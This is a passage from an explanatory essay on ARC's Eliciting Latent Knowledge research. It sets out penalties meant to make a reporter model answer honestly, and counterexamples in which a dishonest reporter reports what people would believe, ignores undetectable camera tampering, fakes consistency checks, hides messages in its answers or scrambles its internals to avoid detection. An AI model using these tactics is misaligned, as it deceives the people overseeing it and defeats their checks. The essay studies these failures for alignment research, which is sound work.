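The people explain the same counts with objects. An A adds four to the count and stays still, and a B adds three and moves back and forth. A C flickers between six and eight. A D adds five and moves diagonally, while an E adds thirteen and moves faster, in a straight line along the grid. Anything more confusing is "Active" if it grows and shrinks at random, or "Stable" if it stays still. The people also know some rules, such as that two objects that collide become Active, and that an Active region sends out a D on 2% of steps and an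 E on 0.1%. Like the predictor, they do inference by discarding whatever doesn't fit, but they consider histories of objects. They can then work out that a D at location (4, 10) at time 30 will be at (5, 11) at time 34.

In the predictor's terms, each object is an exact pattern of cells. D is the pattern that players of the game call a glider, which has five live cells and reappears one cell further along the diagonal every four steps. An honest reporter therefore has a clear way to answer when someone asks how probable it is that a certain place contains a D at a certain time. The translator checks each history in the latent state for D's pattern at that place and time, and adds up the probabilities of the histories that contain it. The simulator works out what counts people would see in each history, runs their inference on those counts to get the probability they would give to a D, and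 averages the results over the predictor's histories. If something else on the grid produced exactly the counts of a D, the simulator would report a D and the translator would not.

Christiano and colleagues assume that matching a pattern and extracting the counts take little code, so the remaining comparison is between the translator's list of patterns and the simulator's rules about objects. As a made-up example, suppose those rules take 2,000 bits to write down, and the translator stores patterns for the five objects A to E, using one bit per cell to record whether it is alive or dead. A glider fits into a 3-by-3 square, which is 9 cells.

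| Cells per object | Translator's patterns (bits) | Simulator's rules (bits) | Lower size penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 45 | 2,000 | Translator |
| 100 | 500 | 2,000 | Translator |
| 400 | 2,000 | 2,000 | Tie |
| 1,000 | 5,000 | 2,000 | Simulator |
| 10,000 | 50,000 | 2,000 | Simulator |

In Conway's Game of Life as players know it, where the familiar objects are small, the translator has a much lower penalty than the simulator. Above 400 cells per object, the simulator's penalty is lower.

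The table fixes the people's rules at 2,000 bits, but Christiano and colleagues expect them to grow with the objects, though more slowly than the number of cells. This growth would only delay the change. If, for example, the rules took an extra 10 bits times the square root of the cell count, the tie would come at about 442 cells instead of 400. A narrow reporter that only answers questions about D would store one pattern instead of five, so with the rules fixed at 2,000 bits, its tie would come at 2,000 cells.

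The assumption of one bit per cell is more open to challenge. A big, repetitive pattern has a much shorter description than a list of its cells, and the dictionary could use that description. The dictionary may not need to describe the pattern at all. Christiano and colleagues suggest that a reporter could store a few facts that single out a concept and leave the rest to a search. Their example is a predictor that thinks in quarks, for which the reporter would store only that diamond is some rare configuration of quarks that occurs in the earth's mantle and is hard and sparkly. Training would then look for a function of the predictor's nodes that agrees with what people already know about diamonds. If a few facts are enough to pick out diamonds, the reporter could be smaller than a simulator that has to store everything people know about them.

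But the simulator also agrees with what people know about diamonds. The search will find it unless the stored facts rule it out, and Christiano and colleagues aren't sure there is a simple enough way to do that.

### How much the limit on physics helps

Christiano and colleagues concede that their example with layers of physics isn't very realistic and can't go on for ever, because the physical world has only finite complexity. Once the predictor works with the most basic fields, there is no lower level to translate from, so the dictionary stops growing.

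This limits the argument, but the size penalty can still fail, because the dictionary only has to become larger than the human model once. In the made-up example, the penalty favours the simulator if the limit is anywhere above 400 cells per object. To rely on the penalty, one would need to know that even the largest possible dictionary is smaller than the human model, and Christiano and colleagues estimate neither size.

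They also think that a deep difference in physics is unusually favourable for regularisation, and expect that if one did occur, a suitable penalty could pick out the translation relatively easily. They worry more about messy mismatches, where translation might be complicated for reasons that have nothing to do with atoms. Their evidence is that the inner workings of existing deep-learning models look quite complex, so translating them may already be complicated. This impression of networks that people don't yet understand could turn out to be wrong, but it is a good enough reason not to assume that the translation is simple.

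The simulator might also be larger than it seems, because it may have to imitate people who have learned from AI assistants. In *ELK prize results*, the Alignment Research Center accepts that this stronger simulator may be too slow or too complex for training to select, but says that showing this would take a new argument. The argument would have to explain why the simulator is complex and why the training data would force a reporter to include that complexity.

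In the same post, the Alignment Research Center discusses a way to avoid comparing the reporters' full sizes. Trainers would build a series of predictors, each slightly more complex than the last, with a reporter for each, and penalise only the difference in size between one reporter and the next. For a simple enough predictor, the translator may be the smallest reporter. After that, a small update to the translator's dictionary should add less to the reporter's size than switching to a simulator, because switching always requires adding a model of the human.

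The counterexample again uses the Game of Life, where a predictor can track cells or gliders, and there may be no method in between. A predictor that has used one method might start using the other as well, averaging the two forecasts with only a little weight on the new one. Its overall behaviour hardly changes, but the translator suddenly needs a second set of translation rules. If those rules are larger than a human model, adding a human simulator to handle whatever the new method represents incurs a smaller penalty. The likely result is a reporter that translates some of the predictor's knowledge and simulates a human for the rest.

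### Looking up and working out

Penalising running time is more promising. To answer even one question, the simulator has to do inference in the human Bayes net, whereas the translator seems only to look up the answer.

The pseudocode times the reporter's answer and uses the elapsed time as the penalty. This works only if the reporter's weights affect how long it runs. Christiano and colleagues say that in practice trainers would calculate how much computation the reporter uses from the architecture and the input, since gradient descent needs a quantity that changes smoothly with the weights. As with size, trainers could also limit the reporter to a single question.

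The first problem is again that if the predictor's Bayes net has 10¹³ nodes, answering almost any question may mean looking at a great many of them, which takes a lot of computation even if the work on each node is trivial. In the Game of Life, the translator has to compare every cell of a pattern, so its running time grows in proportion to the number of cells. The simulator's running time grows more slowly, because the people observe bigger objects more coarsely.

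Both reporters go through every history in the latent state. Suppose that for each of these the simulator has to check 10,000 possible histories of objects, at 10 steps each. That is 100,000 steps, so the translator is faster only if an object has fewer than 100,000 cells.

But 10,000 possible histories is very few. With 44 uncertain true-or-false facts, there are 2⁴⁴ combinations, or about 1.8 × 10¹³. A simulator that spent one step on each combination would be slower than a translator that spent one step on every node of the 10¹³-node predictor. Exact inference in a realistic human model takes far too much computation, so Christiano and colleagues have the simulator do the best inference it can, which has no fixed running time.

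Penalising running time may give the translator a lasting advantage, because it can reuse the inference the predictor has already done in its own Bayes net to forecast the footage. For instance, when an operator tampers with the camera through one of a hundred software weaknesses, the translator can read from the latent state which one the predictor has found, while the simulator has to search for signs of all hundred. A bigger predictor does more inference that the translator can reuse, so the advantage could grow along with the computation that translation requires.

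### Are the training questions hard enough?

Under a time penalty, this advantage helps the translator only if the training questions require difficult inference. If the simulator can do well in training with easy inference, its running time no longer depends on the size of the predictor, so for a big enough predictor it is again faster than the translator.

Christiano and colleagues use encryption to show how hard it is to find suitable questions. An operator's encrypted message would defeat any observer, but the predictor probably couldn't decipher it either, so the translator would have nothing to read, and the question would penalise both reporters equally. A useful training question has to be one where

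- a person, such as the operator, knows the right answer,
- the predictor has worked out the answer while making its forecast, and
- working out the answer from the footage and the actions is expensive.

Even many such questions might not be enough, because other shortcuts might speed up the simulator more than turning it into a translator would. The trainers would have to rule this out.

Still, Christiano and colleagues found this counterexample much less discouraging than the earlier ones. They could not rule out a clever dataset on which the translator's advantage in computation is large enough, and they left the question for further research. A later post, *Musings on the Speed Prior*, describes them as optimistic that a time penalty may be a viable way to select the translator. This is fair if "may" is read as stating only a possibility, since nobody had proposed such a dataset. For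 practical use, Christiano and colleagues recommend training questions that are as demanding as possible for a bad reporter and easy for anyone who knows what really happened. They say they have no good recipe for writing such questions and would rely on highly skilled people to invent them case by case.

It might also be enough if the fastest reporter relied only partly on translation. Suppose the reporter with the lowest total contains the dictionary and consults it often, but also uses shortcuts that sometimes give false answers. This reporter would still be dishonest in some scenes. But Christiano and colleagues think the hardest part of the problem is finding any objective for which translation is part of the best solution, and this objective would meet that condition.

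The trainers would then need to extract the dictionary. If they knew the shortcuts, they could search for the information that gives the lowest total when a reporter uses it together with those shortcuts. That information should be the dictionary, and they could then use it alone. Since they won't know the shortcuts in advance, Christiano and colleagues suggest imitative generalisation, in which a person with AI assistants plays the training game as well as possible, shortcuts included, while the learning process searches for information that helps them play it. The same person then uses that information to give honest answers.

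They think better regularisers could plausibly produce a reporter of this mixed kind, but put the chance below 50%. This would also depend on the learning process presenting the dictionary in a form people can use, which may be harder than building it directly into a network.

### When the predictor already models people

The only reason to expect the simulator to be large was the assumption that it needs its own model of how people think. But a reporter that reads the predictor's activations can use the predictor's model instead, as Christiano had already noted in *Teaching ML to answer questions honestly*. Christiano and colleagues think the reporter will almost inevitably reuse some of that model if it is trained together with the predictor.

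Here internal access helps the simulator, which is the wrong reporter. A simulator that reuses the predictor's model needs only enough code to find that model and feed the footage into it. If this took 100 bits instead of 2,000 in the made-up Game of Life example, the two reporters would tie at 20 cells per object instead of 400. A size penalty would then favour the simulator in all but the simplest worlds. A time penalty might also favour it if the predictor has already computed what a person watching the footage would conclude, because the simulator could then look up its answer as the translator does.

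ARC set the borrowing case aside, although it seriously threatens both penalties, because a method that only prevents borrowing does not defeat a simulator with its own model of people. Defeating that simulator requires something other than simplicity, and in most other respects the two kinds of simulator behave alike. Christiano and colleagues concluded that the reporter with its own model is probably the harder case, and that they should avoid techniques that work only against borrowing. The reporter with its own model is also the simpler counterexample to explain, and it applies to predictors in any domain, including those that contain no people. They call the change of focus a small step forward.

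Christiano and colleagues are quite sceptical that the predictor's model of people could help the honest reporter instead. Both reporters give a full account of how people answer questions, so any advantage for the translator has to come from the rest of the predictor. The researchers expect that methods which exploit the shared model would at best return the problem to the case where the predictor contains no people, and there the simulator is still smaller whenever the dictionary is longer than the human model.

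## Penalising the way the reporter uses the predictor

A penalty on size or running time can favour the simulator because it doesn't depend on how the reporter uses the predictor. Christiano and colleagues also tried three penalties that do. They depend on whether the reporter needs the finished footage to answer, whether it would work just as well with another predictor, and whether its answers about different scenes are consistent with one another.

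To check any of this, trainers have to follow the order in which the predictor computes its results, alter its weights, or run it on many unlabelled scenes. The predictor's forecast for one scene isn't enough. The impossibility theorem of Friedl and colleagues doesn't rule out such methods, because the methods favour some reporters over others that do equally well in training.

### Charging for late results

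A predictor computes the later footage last, after it has worked out what happens to the diamond. An honest answer about the diamond therefore shouldn't need the finished footage, and a reporter that depends on it is suspicious.

The reporter can choose which of the predictor's activations to read, and the penalty counts all the computation that produced them. This is much like attaching a question-answering part to every layer of a network and preferring the ones that branch off early. The penalty also counts the reporter's own computation, because otherwise the reporter could avoid the penalty by reading only the predictor's inputs and redoing all of its work. Trainers apply the penalty to each question separately, so training favours the reporter with the lowest average penalty.

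Suppose a robber puts a fake screen in front of the camera and steals the diamond, and the screen rips long after he leaves. If the predictor works through events in the order they happen, the translator can answer "no" as soon as the predictor has worked out the theft. The simulator has to wait until the predictor has worked out whether the footage will contain a clue, because a person's answer depends on that. If the theft happens at minute 10 and the rip at minute 60, and each minute takes the predictor one unit of computation, the penalty for the predictor's work is 10 units for the translator and 60 for the simulator.

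In the pseudocode, Christiano and colleagues combine the two penalties by changing what the reporter receives. The predictor samples the numbers in its latent state z one at a time. Each number depends on the ones before it and on a random draw, and the same draws always produce the same z. The reporter gets the draws, the earlier footage and the planned actions, but not z. To use any number in z, it has to recompute that number and every number that goes into it, so later numbers take longer. The combined penalty is the reporter's running time.

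*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) gives some experimental support for the idea that the order of computation matters. The researchers trained language models to make systematic errors on certain prompts. Simple classifiers that read a model's activations, especially in the middle layers, usually found what the model knew regardless of its answer. But the researchers chose the rule that produced the errors, whereas in the hard cases for ELK the reporter finds its own way to get a low loss.

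The penalty causes problems when the predictor does so much computation that every further step is heavily penalised. A reporter then does best to read the predictor's results gradually, from the beginning, and to answer once further reading is unlikely to improve the answer enough to justify the penalty. It also benefits from looking for an argument that the answer is already certain, perhaps by running a rough, fast model of the vault. Suppose following the predictor to the end takes 1,000 units of computation and looking for such an argument takes 5. The search is worthwhile if it succeeds more than once in 200 attempts.

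An honest reporter would stop only when it found an argument that the diamond really stays. A bad reporter could also stop when it found an argument that people will believe the diamond stays, so it never stops later than the honest reporter and sometimes stops sooner. People's beliefs are true in the labelled scenes, so this extra reason for stopping never leads to a wrong answer there, and training can favour the bad reporter if the extra reason saves time in any of these scenes. Christiano and colleagues add that the bad reporter could be faster still by saying "the diamond is in the room" as soon as it is very unlikely that a person will be very confident of the opposite.

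Suppose a careful robber first tampers with the camera so that it will show the diamond whatever happens. He will steal the diamond later, but only if he is certain that nobody can find out. Once he has tampered with the camera, the owner won't believe that the diamond was stolen, though it is still unclear whether the robber will take it. The bad reporter can read the predictor only up to this point and answer that nobody stole the diamond, while the translator has to read on to the point where the robber acts.

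The vault's own plan could work the same way. If the reporter misses only tampering that settles people's beliefs early, a search for plans with good footage and reassuring answers will favour that kind of tampering. This makes the flaw much more serious than an occasional error about an unusual burglar.

The reporter in this counterexample still translates to some extent, because it also looks for evidence that the diamond is really there. Christiano and colleagues cite it as an example of the kind of mixed reporter from which trainers might extract a dictionary.

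Predictors that train smaller models of their own while they run are a separate difficulty. To read such an inner model, the outer reporter would have to train an inner reporter. Christiano and colleagues don't find it particularly plausible that the preference for early results would carry over to the inner reporter, because finding that reporter takes far more computation than using it to answer a question. The penalty would therefore depend mostly on the search for the inner reporter and very little on which results it reads.

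Limiting the number of activations that the reporter may read doesn't avoid the original counterexample. As the Alignment Research Center explained in 2022, determining what people will believe may sometimes require fewer activations than determining what is true. Trainers could instead fix the permitted activations in advance for each question, but then an honest reporter might not find the answer. A predictor might, for example, keep a list of claims in an internal language and store each new fact wherever there was room.

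### Reporters that fit too many predictors

A translator depends on how a particular predictor represents the world. To tell whether there is a diamond in the room, it might check whether nodes 38 and 187 of the predictor's Bayes net are equal. If somebody rearranges the net, those nodes will stand for something else and the translator's answers will be meaningless. The simulator needs only the nodes for the footage and the actions, so it can work with any predictor that represents these in the same way.

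Christiano and colleagues therefore suggest penalising the logarithm of the number of predictors a reporter works well with, in addition to its size or running time. A reporter works well with a predictor, roughly, if its answers look plausible to a person given the predicted footage.

The penalty uses a logarithm because adding it to the reporter's size gives the number of bits needed to describe the reporter and the predictor together. If a reporter works with 2¹⁰⁰ predictors, for example, anyone who already has the reporter needs another 100 bits to specify which of them is the real one. The simulator contains little information about how the predictor works, while the translator's dictionary also describes a lot of the predictor, so some of its bits help describe both. The translator can therefore be larger than the simulator and still give a shorter joint description.

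Nobody can count all possible predictors, so the pseudocode measures how easily gradient descent finds a simpler one that suits the reporter:

1. Measure how badly a predictor fits the reporter. Take earlier footage and actions from the data, have the predictor make up the later footage, ask the reporter a question about the scene, and let the judge score the answer.
2. Start from the real predictor's weights and use gradient descent to find an alternative for which the sum of this misfit and the sum of its squared weights is as low as possible.
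3. Subtract the alternative's total from the real predictor's total, and add the reporter's size.

The difference in the third step is large for the simulator because it works with any predictor that produces plausible footage, so the search can find an alternative much simpler than the real predictor. With a translator, the search can remove much less, because the alternative has to keep the nodes that the dictionary refers to.

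Searching for an alternative at every step of training would be very slow, so Christiano and colleagues would instead train a single alternative alongside the real predictor and keep improving it. This would also stop the reporter from lowering its penalty by making the search so difficult that it fails, which it could learn to do if each search started afresh. Christiano and colleagues think a real algorithm would have to measure how much the reporter helps to describe each small step of the predictor's training, not just the finished network.

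The judge's test is also too weak. Since the alternative makes up its own footage, it could predict with certainty that nothing interesting ever happens, and then almost any reporter would give plausible answers. A stronger test would check conditional probabilities, such as how likely a block is to be in a certain place if it was there a moment ago. A predictor that makes almost every event far too unlikely would fail it. But people are wrong about some of these probabilities, so the test has to allow for their errors without accepting everything. Christiano and colleagues left this unresolved because they didn't think it was the main obstacle.

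The main obstacle is a simulator that checks which predictor it is reading. It memorises what the predictor should look like, answers as a person would if everything matches, and outputs nonsense otherwise. Such a reporter works with exactly one predictor, so it gets the best possible score for specificity. One random spot check before each answer is enough to make some of its answers inconsistent whenever the predictor differs from the memorised one, and a few more checks can make it more sensitive to the predictor's details than the translator is.

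This takes hardly any time, but the reporter must store a description of the predictor, which leaves some hope for the translator. The made-up numbers below illustrate this, using the 2,000-bit simulator from the Game of Life example and the 5,000-bit dictionary for objects of 1,000 cells each. They rest on the simplifying assumption that an ordinary simulator gives no information about the predictor.

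| Predictor | Reporter | Reporter's size (bits) | Bits still needed for the predictor | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complex (1,000,000 bits) | Translator | 5,000 | 996,000 | 1,001,000 |
| Complex | Simulator | 2,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,002,000 |
| Complex | Simulator that checks | 1,002,000 | 0 | 1,002,000 |
| Simple (200 bits) | Translator | 5,000 | 0 | 5,000 |
| Simple | Simulator | 2,000 | 200 | 2,200 |
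| Simple | Simulator that checks | 2,200 | 0 | 2,200 |

With the complex predictor, the translator has the lowest total because its dictionary saves 4,000 bits of the predictor's description. The simple predictor's description is only 200 bits long, so the dictionary can't save nearly enough to make up for the translator's size.

By this count, the check doesn't lower the simulator's total, since it only moves the description of the predictor into the reporter. It would lower the total if trainers rewarded specificity more heavily than they penalised size, because each memorised bit would then add more reward than penalty. That is presumably why Christiano and colleagues say the trade-off between the two must be exactly 1.

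A predictor with a huge number of nodes can still be simple to describe if it reuses the same few rules. In physics, a great many atoms obey the same laws, and in the Game of Life a few rules govern a grid of any size. But Christiano and colleagues note that a good predictor must also represent the world's starting conditions, which have to include people, whose psychology is complicated. They don't think this makes the method work, since the simulator describes that part just as well as the translator does. The predictor might also contain simpler starting conditions from which people evolve. They don't consider the question completely settled, though.

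Two entrants in the Alignment Research Center's 2022 prize contest suggested a stricter version that also penalises a reporter if it could easily be turned into one that works with many predictors. This would penalise a simulator with a removable check. The Center replied that training might find a scrambled version of the same reporter, in which removing the check is as hard as learning a simulator from scratch. If the original simulator is much smaller than the translator, the scrambled version can also be smaller than the translator.

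Christiano and colleagues still see significant promise in the penalty when the reporter is much less complex than the predictor, which they think is probably the typical case. The counterexample depends on the opposite case, where a dictionary is longer than the description of the predictor it covers.

### Answers that do not fit together

For each scene, the simulator gives whatever answer a person would find most convincing, without regard to its answers about other scenes. Christiano and colleagues suggest running the same predictor on many inputs and looking for patterns in the answers. For example, two scenes might have nearly identical actions and footage, with obvious tampering in only one. If the reporter mentions tampering only in that one, it may be reporting what people could detect.

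The algorithm tests one quantity at a time, described in ordinary language with a list of its possible values. It repeatedly draws earlier footage and actions from a dataset, has the predictor infer the latent state, and asks the reporter which value fits best. The counts give a probability for each value. A person then judges how implausible these probabilities would be if the predictor were good and the translator honest, and the penalty rises with the implausibility. Choosing quantities at random would be slow, so Christiano and colleagues would rather search for ones likely to expose an inconsistency.

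They illustrate this with a robber who will steal the diamond unless the vault stops him. The vault has a 1% chance of stopping him and a 1% chance of tampering with the sensors so that nothing seems to have happened. The diamond therefore appears safe about 2% of the time. Some of the vault's plans also have an innocent-looking property X. For example, a plan might repeatedly read one place in memory, which can corrupt neighbouring places and eventually the camera.

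The predictor understands this mechanism, so given X it assigns a 49% chance to tampering and a 1% chance to a real defence, and so a 50% chance that the diamond will look safe. People can notice X, though perhaps only with a lot of work, but they don't know that it matters. They still assign a 1% chance to each, and so a 2% chance that the diamond will look safe.

The simulator takes the footage from the predictor and interprets it as the person would. In half of the scenes with X, the footage shows a safe diamond. A person who sees this knows that the vault either tampered with the camera or stopped the robber, and finds the two equally likely. The simulator therefore reports each in about half of these scenes, or 25% of all scenes with X. It almost never reports both, because either event is enough to explain the footage.

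| Reporter | Tampering | Real defence | Both | Both, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translator | 49% | 1% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Simulator | 25% | 25% | 0.25% | 6% |

Christiano and colleagues also give 0.5% for the simulator's "both". That is the probability in scenes where the diamond looks safe. Only half of the scenes with X look safe, so the probability over all scenes with X is about 0.25%. Either figure is far below 6%, so the simulator's answers are strongly negatively correlated, unlike the translator's.

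People can spot this correlation without understanding what X does, by collecting the reporter's answers on whether X holds, whether there was tampering, whether the diamond is safe and whether it looks safe. The frequencies of the 16 possible combinations show that X makes a safe-looking diamond far more common than people expected, so the trainers know which correlation to look for. If X had made it rarer than expected, the simulator would have produced a positive correlation instead. In this example the correlation disappears only when the predictor's estimate of how often the diamond will look safe matches the person's.

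The real events might also be negatively correlated. For example, the vault might have enough resources to tamper with the camera or to fight off the robber, but not both. The translator would then report a negative correlation too, so trainers couldn't simply forbid such correlations. Christiano and colleagues reply that the simulator's correlation would be more strongly negative whenever the predictor expects a safe-looking diamond more often than people do.

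More generally, Christiano and colleagues hope that comparisons between scenes can supply the difficult inference that a time penalty needs. If the trainers pick scenes at random, a reporter answering about one scene has no information about which others they will compare it with, and there are exponentially many possible sets. They liken this to a result in complexity theory about a weak examiner who questions powerful witnesses. A single witness can work out the most convincing thing to say, but two witnesses who can't communicate must give answers that agree whatever the examiner asks each of them, which is generally much harder to fake. Answering truthfully might then be the quickest way for a reporter to stay consistent.

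### Faking the correlations

A bad reporter could try to produce answers that pass the checks. Christiano and colleagues sketch how it might do this for correlations like the one in the example:

1. Use human simulation to get a first set of probabilities for everything in the person's Bayes net.
2. Look for properties X, Y and Z such that X holds in the current scene and simulation is likely to produce a suspicious correlation between Y and Z.
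3. Shift the probabilities of Y and Z so that the correlation moves the other way, while leaving the predictions about the footage unchanged.
4. Repeat this for enough properties to lower the penalty by more than simulation raises it.

The bad reporter might even look more consistent than an honest one. People's expectations contain systematic errors, so an honest reporter will sometimes seem implausible to them, while the bad reporter can make the correlations between its answers as strong as the test rewards. Christiano and colleagues said they had very little idea whether this problem rules out approaches based on consistency.

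Most of this work depends only on the person's model, so it becomes negligible compared with the work of running a large enough predictor. The exception is finding out which way the person is wrong. In the example, the reporter has to know that X makes a safe-looking diamond more likely than people think, or it might push the correlation the wrong way. The obvious way to find out is to run the predictor on several scenes with X, which takes longer with a larger predictor.

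A model of intermediate size could avoid this. Suppose the person's Bayes net has size N, the intermediate model 2N and the predictor 10¹² × N. Where the intermediate model's answer differs from the person's, the person is probably wrong, so the reporter can learn the direction without running the predictor. If the reporter runs the intermediate model a million times, and each run takes computation in proportion to the model's size, the total is 2 million × N. Even if translation needs only a thousandth of the predictor's nodes, translation takes a billion × N, or 500 times as much.

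This works only if the intermediate model is good enough to detect the error. A model twice the size of the person's might have no information about memory corruption, and then the reporter couldn't use it to work out what to fake. A builder could look for checks that depend on facts only the full predictor has learned. Christiano and colleagues' counterexample doesn't rule out such checks, although the breaker could reply by assuming a better intermediate model that is still tiny compared with the predictor.

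They also give two more general reasons for pessimism. First, people usually find several consistent stories for the same facts, and choose between them partly because they expect simple explanations that worked before to work again. If no bad reporter could pass the consistency checks, the checks would be enough to establish the truth without that expectation. Second, passing the checks depends mostly on what people can notice, so there are probably some worlds in which faking consistent answers is fast.

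Christiano and colleagues call this argument "very far from watertight". They hadn't specified the checks and the cheating method precisely enough to verify that the bad reporter would get a low loss, and they say they would want to do this before rejecting a particular proposal. They think it quite possible that some consistency check gives the translator a large advantage in computation.

### By-products of simulation

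The human simulator is dishonest because its answers follow people's beliefs even when those beliefs are false. Waiting for the footage, working with any predictor and producing odd correlations are by-products of that simulation. Penalising a by-product pushes the reporter to remove it, which the reporter can often do without becoming honest. This adjustment has to be easier than switching to translation, so the counterexamples need a very large predictor or, for the reporter that checks, a large one with a short description.

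Each counterexample also addresses only one penalty. A reporter trained under all the penalties at once would have to answer early, recognise its predictor and fake the right correlations. Faking them may require it to consider many other scenes, and the penalty on computation would count the time this takes. In practice, Christiano and colleagues would train some reporters with the penalty for late results and others with a combination of penalties based on size, time and fit with many predictors, and would add the strongest consistency checks they could find.

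They had first thought the core of the problem was to find any loss that favours the translator over the simulator. By the end of 2021, several of their methods seemed to do this in the simplest version of the counterexample, and they were no longer sure whether there was a fundamental difficulty or just many technical problems with particular methods. If there was a fundamental difficulty, they didn't think anyone had yet found a counterexample that isolated it.

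## What the 2022 prize contest added

In early 2022, ARC offered the public prizes for training methods that handled every counterexample it had found so far, and it looked for new counterexamples to the entries. According to *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the contest was mostly meant to find researchers ARC might hire. At the time, ARC consisted of only Christiano and Xu.

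### Rules and results

The Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* listed features that a difficult world might have. An entry had to work in a world with all of them at once. Some came from ARC's counterexamples to its own penalties: translation can take an unlimited amount of code and computation, simulation stays cheap for any question that a human interrogator can think of, people's beliefs may be predictable before the truth is, and the predictor has a short description despite its size. The others concerned tampering:

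- Some plans lead to tampering that the predictor foresees and people can't notice. Afterwards, possibly nothing anyone does will reveal it, because the camera and the controls may be connected to a convincing simulation.
- These plans don't resemble, in any way people could understand, the plans that lead to noticeable tampering.

The features about tampering mean trainers can't count on catching it later or learning to recognise it from clumsier attempts. Entrants could also argue that some of the features were impossible or couldn't occur together. ARC warned that it would often assume the model would choose its outputs to minimise whatever loss they proposed, and that better data alone probably wouldn't be enough.

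The Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered $5,000 for any method that forced it to come up with a new counterexample, and $50,000 for a proposal it hadn't considered that seemed promising enough or took a new idea to break. It also gave a total of $11,000 to David Dalrymple, Ramana Kumar, John Maxwell and Yonadav Shavit for earlier proposals, and added the counterexamples to its list. ARC discussed several such ideas in a separate post, with one or two counterexamples to each.

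The Alignment Research Center (ARC) reported in *ELK First Round Contest Winners* that it evaluated 30 proposals from 25 people in the first round, which covered entries sent before 14 January, and awarded $70,000. By the end of the contest, ARC had received 197 proposals and, by its own account, awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. The 32 prizes averaged about $7,800, and nobody received the $50,000 prize.

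ARC received more good entries than it expected, and some contained perspectives, tricks or counterexamples it hadn't seen before. But most explored approaches it had already considered, and it admitted it had underestimated how much the proposals would converge. The convergence is only weak evidence that few other ideas exist, because the entrants all started from the same document and list of counterexamples.

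### Rewarding answers that carry information

If two worlds produce the same footage but the diamond is missing from one, only the translator's answers differ between them. Some entrants proposed rewarding this difference directly, by favouring reporters whose answers change with the latent state or are hard to predict.

A simulator can earn this reward by using the latent state as a source of random numbers. It estimates how probable a person would find each possible story after watching the footage, then uses the latent state to pick one with those probabilities. Suppose a person would think there is a 90% chance that the diamond is safe and a 10% chance that it was stolen. The simulator turns the latent state into a number between 0 and 1, and answers "stolen" if the number is below 0.1. Its answers depend on the latent state but not on what actually happened to the diamond. In the training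 scenes, people are confident and right, so the pick is almost always correct. ARC's list already included this counterexample, so even the best proposals of this kind received only honourable mentions.

The most popular idea among the winners was to reward useful answers instead of merely varied ones. Trainers give the reporter's answers to a second AI and reward the reporter if the answers help that AI with a task. The task was usually to guess the predictor's activations, but it could also be to predict later observations, tamper with the sensors, or defend them. Randomly picked answers don't help a second AI with limited computing power, because working back from them to the activations may be very hard.

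However, the reporter can hide messages in its answers (steganography). If it can phrase "yes" in eight ways, its choice of phrasing conveys three bits of information. It can also make up answers to questions that people can't settle. If there are 40 such yes-or-no questions, and the second AI could guess each true answer with 90% confidence, honest answers convey about 19 bits, while made-up answers can convey 40. The Alignment Research Center thinks the reporter can essentially always hide messages in ways like these, so it gave only honourable mentions to entries that simple steganography defeated.

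The prize-winning entries made it harder for the reporter to hide messages in its answers. They allowed only a few possible answers or removed the phrasing, and they required answers to fit together, so the reporter couldn't make up each one separately. It would instead have to encode its message by choosing among whole worlds that a person would find believable. ARC wasn't sure that a reporter could do this with a reasonable amount of computation, but it could imagine cases where it might. For example, what happens on the far side of the Moon has no bearing on other answers, so the reporter can describe it in any way that suits the message. Trainers could avoid such irrelevant questions, but wherever tampering is possible, the footage also leaves many relevant facts open. Whether anyone tampered with the camera is one of those facts, so the reporter could use even that answer to encode its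 message.

### Looking for a model of people inside the reporter

A human simulator does inference in the human's model of the world, so it should contain something that would help to predict people. Some entrants proposed to look for this and penalise it, in one of three ways:

- train another model to predict human behaviour from the reporter's activations;
- measure how much one has to change the reporter before it predicts people well;
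- compare the reporter's structure with that of a model known to predict people.

The test has to cover something other than the training questions, because an honest reporter also matches people's answers on those. Trainers could use questions that people are unsure about, which aren't in the training set, or people's estimates of their own uncertainty.

ARC's counterexample is a simulator deliberately scrambled by program obfuscation, which rewrites a program so that it gives the same outputs but its code no longer reveals how it works. Programmers do a crude version of this when they rename variables and make the instructions harder to follow to deter copying. Cryptographers want a version that withstands every feasible attack.

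Someone can understand every instruction in a program and still be unable to tell which inputs make it do a particular thing. Suppose a program stores the number 8051 and opens a lock if someone enters a number that divides it exactly, other than 1 and 8051. Anyone can read this program and run it on any input, but to find out which inputs open the lock, they have to discover that 8051 is 83 × 97. That is easy, but if the program instead stored the product of two prime numbers with several hundred digits each, there would be no known feasible way to find them on an ordinary computer.

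A second program could store the two primes and open the lock if the input is either of them. It behaves exactly like the first, but anyone who reads it can see the primes. Indistinguishability obfuscation hides that difference. Given two programs of the same size that produce the same output for every input, it scrambles both so that no feasible test can tell which original a scrambled program came from.

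If somebody could extract the primes from the scrambled version of the second program, they could try the same method on the scrambled version of the first. If it worked, they would have a feasible way to factor the huge number, and if it didn't, they would have a way to tell the two scrambled programs apart. So nobody can extract the primes as long as factoring is hard and the obfuscator works, even though the second program was written using them and all of its scrambled code is public.

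Anyone who has a network's weights can compute its answer about any scene, but they may not be able to find out whether the network contains a model of people, or to reuse that model if it does.

In 2001, Boaz Barak and colleagues proved that no obfuscator can make every program reveal only what one could learn by running it. Indistinguishability obfuscation is a weaker goal, and in the 2010s researchers found the first evidence that it was feasible. *Visions in Theoretical Computer Science* (2021), a report on a 2020 workshop, still lists two challenges: making obfuscation practical, and basing it on widely studied assumptions, such as the difficulty of factoring large numbers. *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions* (2020) addresses the second. The Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) argument only needs obfuscation to be possible, which ARC said was widely considered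 plausible. ARC added that simpler kinds of scrambling would defeat each of the contest entries.

The made-up Game of Life numbers show why scrambling defeats the test. With objects of 10,000 cells each, the translator's dictionary takes 50,000 bits and the simulator's rules take 2,000. Suppose scrambling makes the simulator ten times as large, and an ordinary simulator needs only 100 more bits to become a general predictor of human behaviour.

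| Reporter | Size (bits) | Extra bits needed to predict people |
|---|---|---|
| Translator | 50,000 | 2,000 |
| Ordinary simulator | 2,000 | 100 |
| Scrambled simulator | 20,000 | 2,000 |

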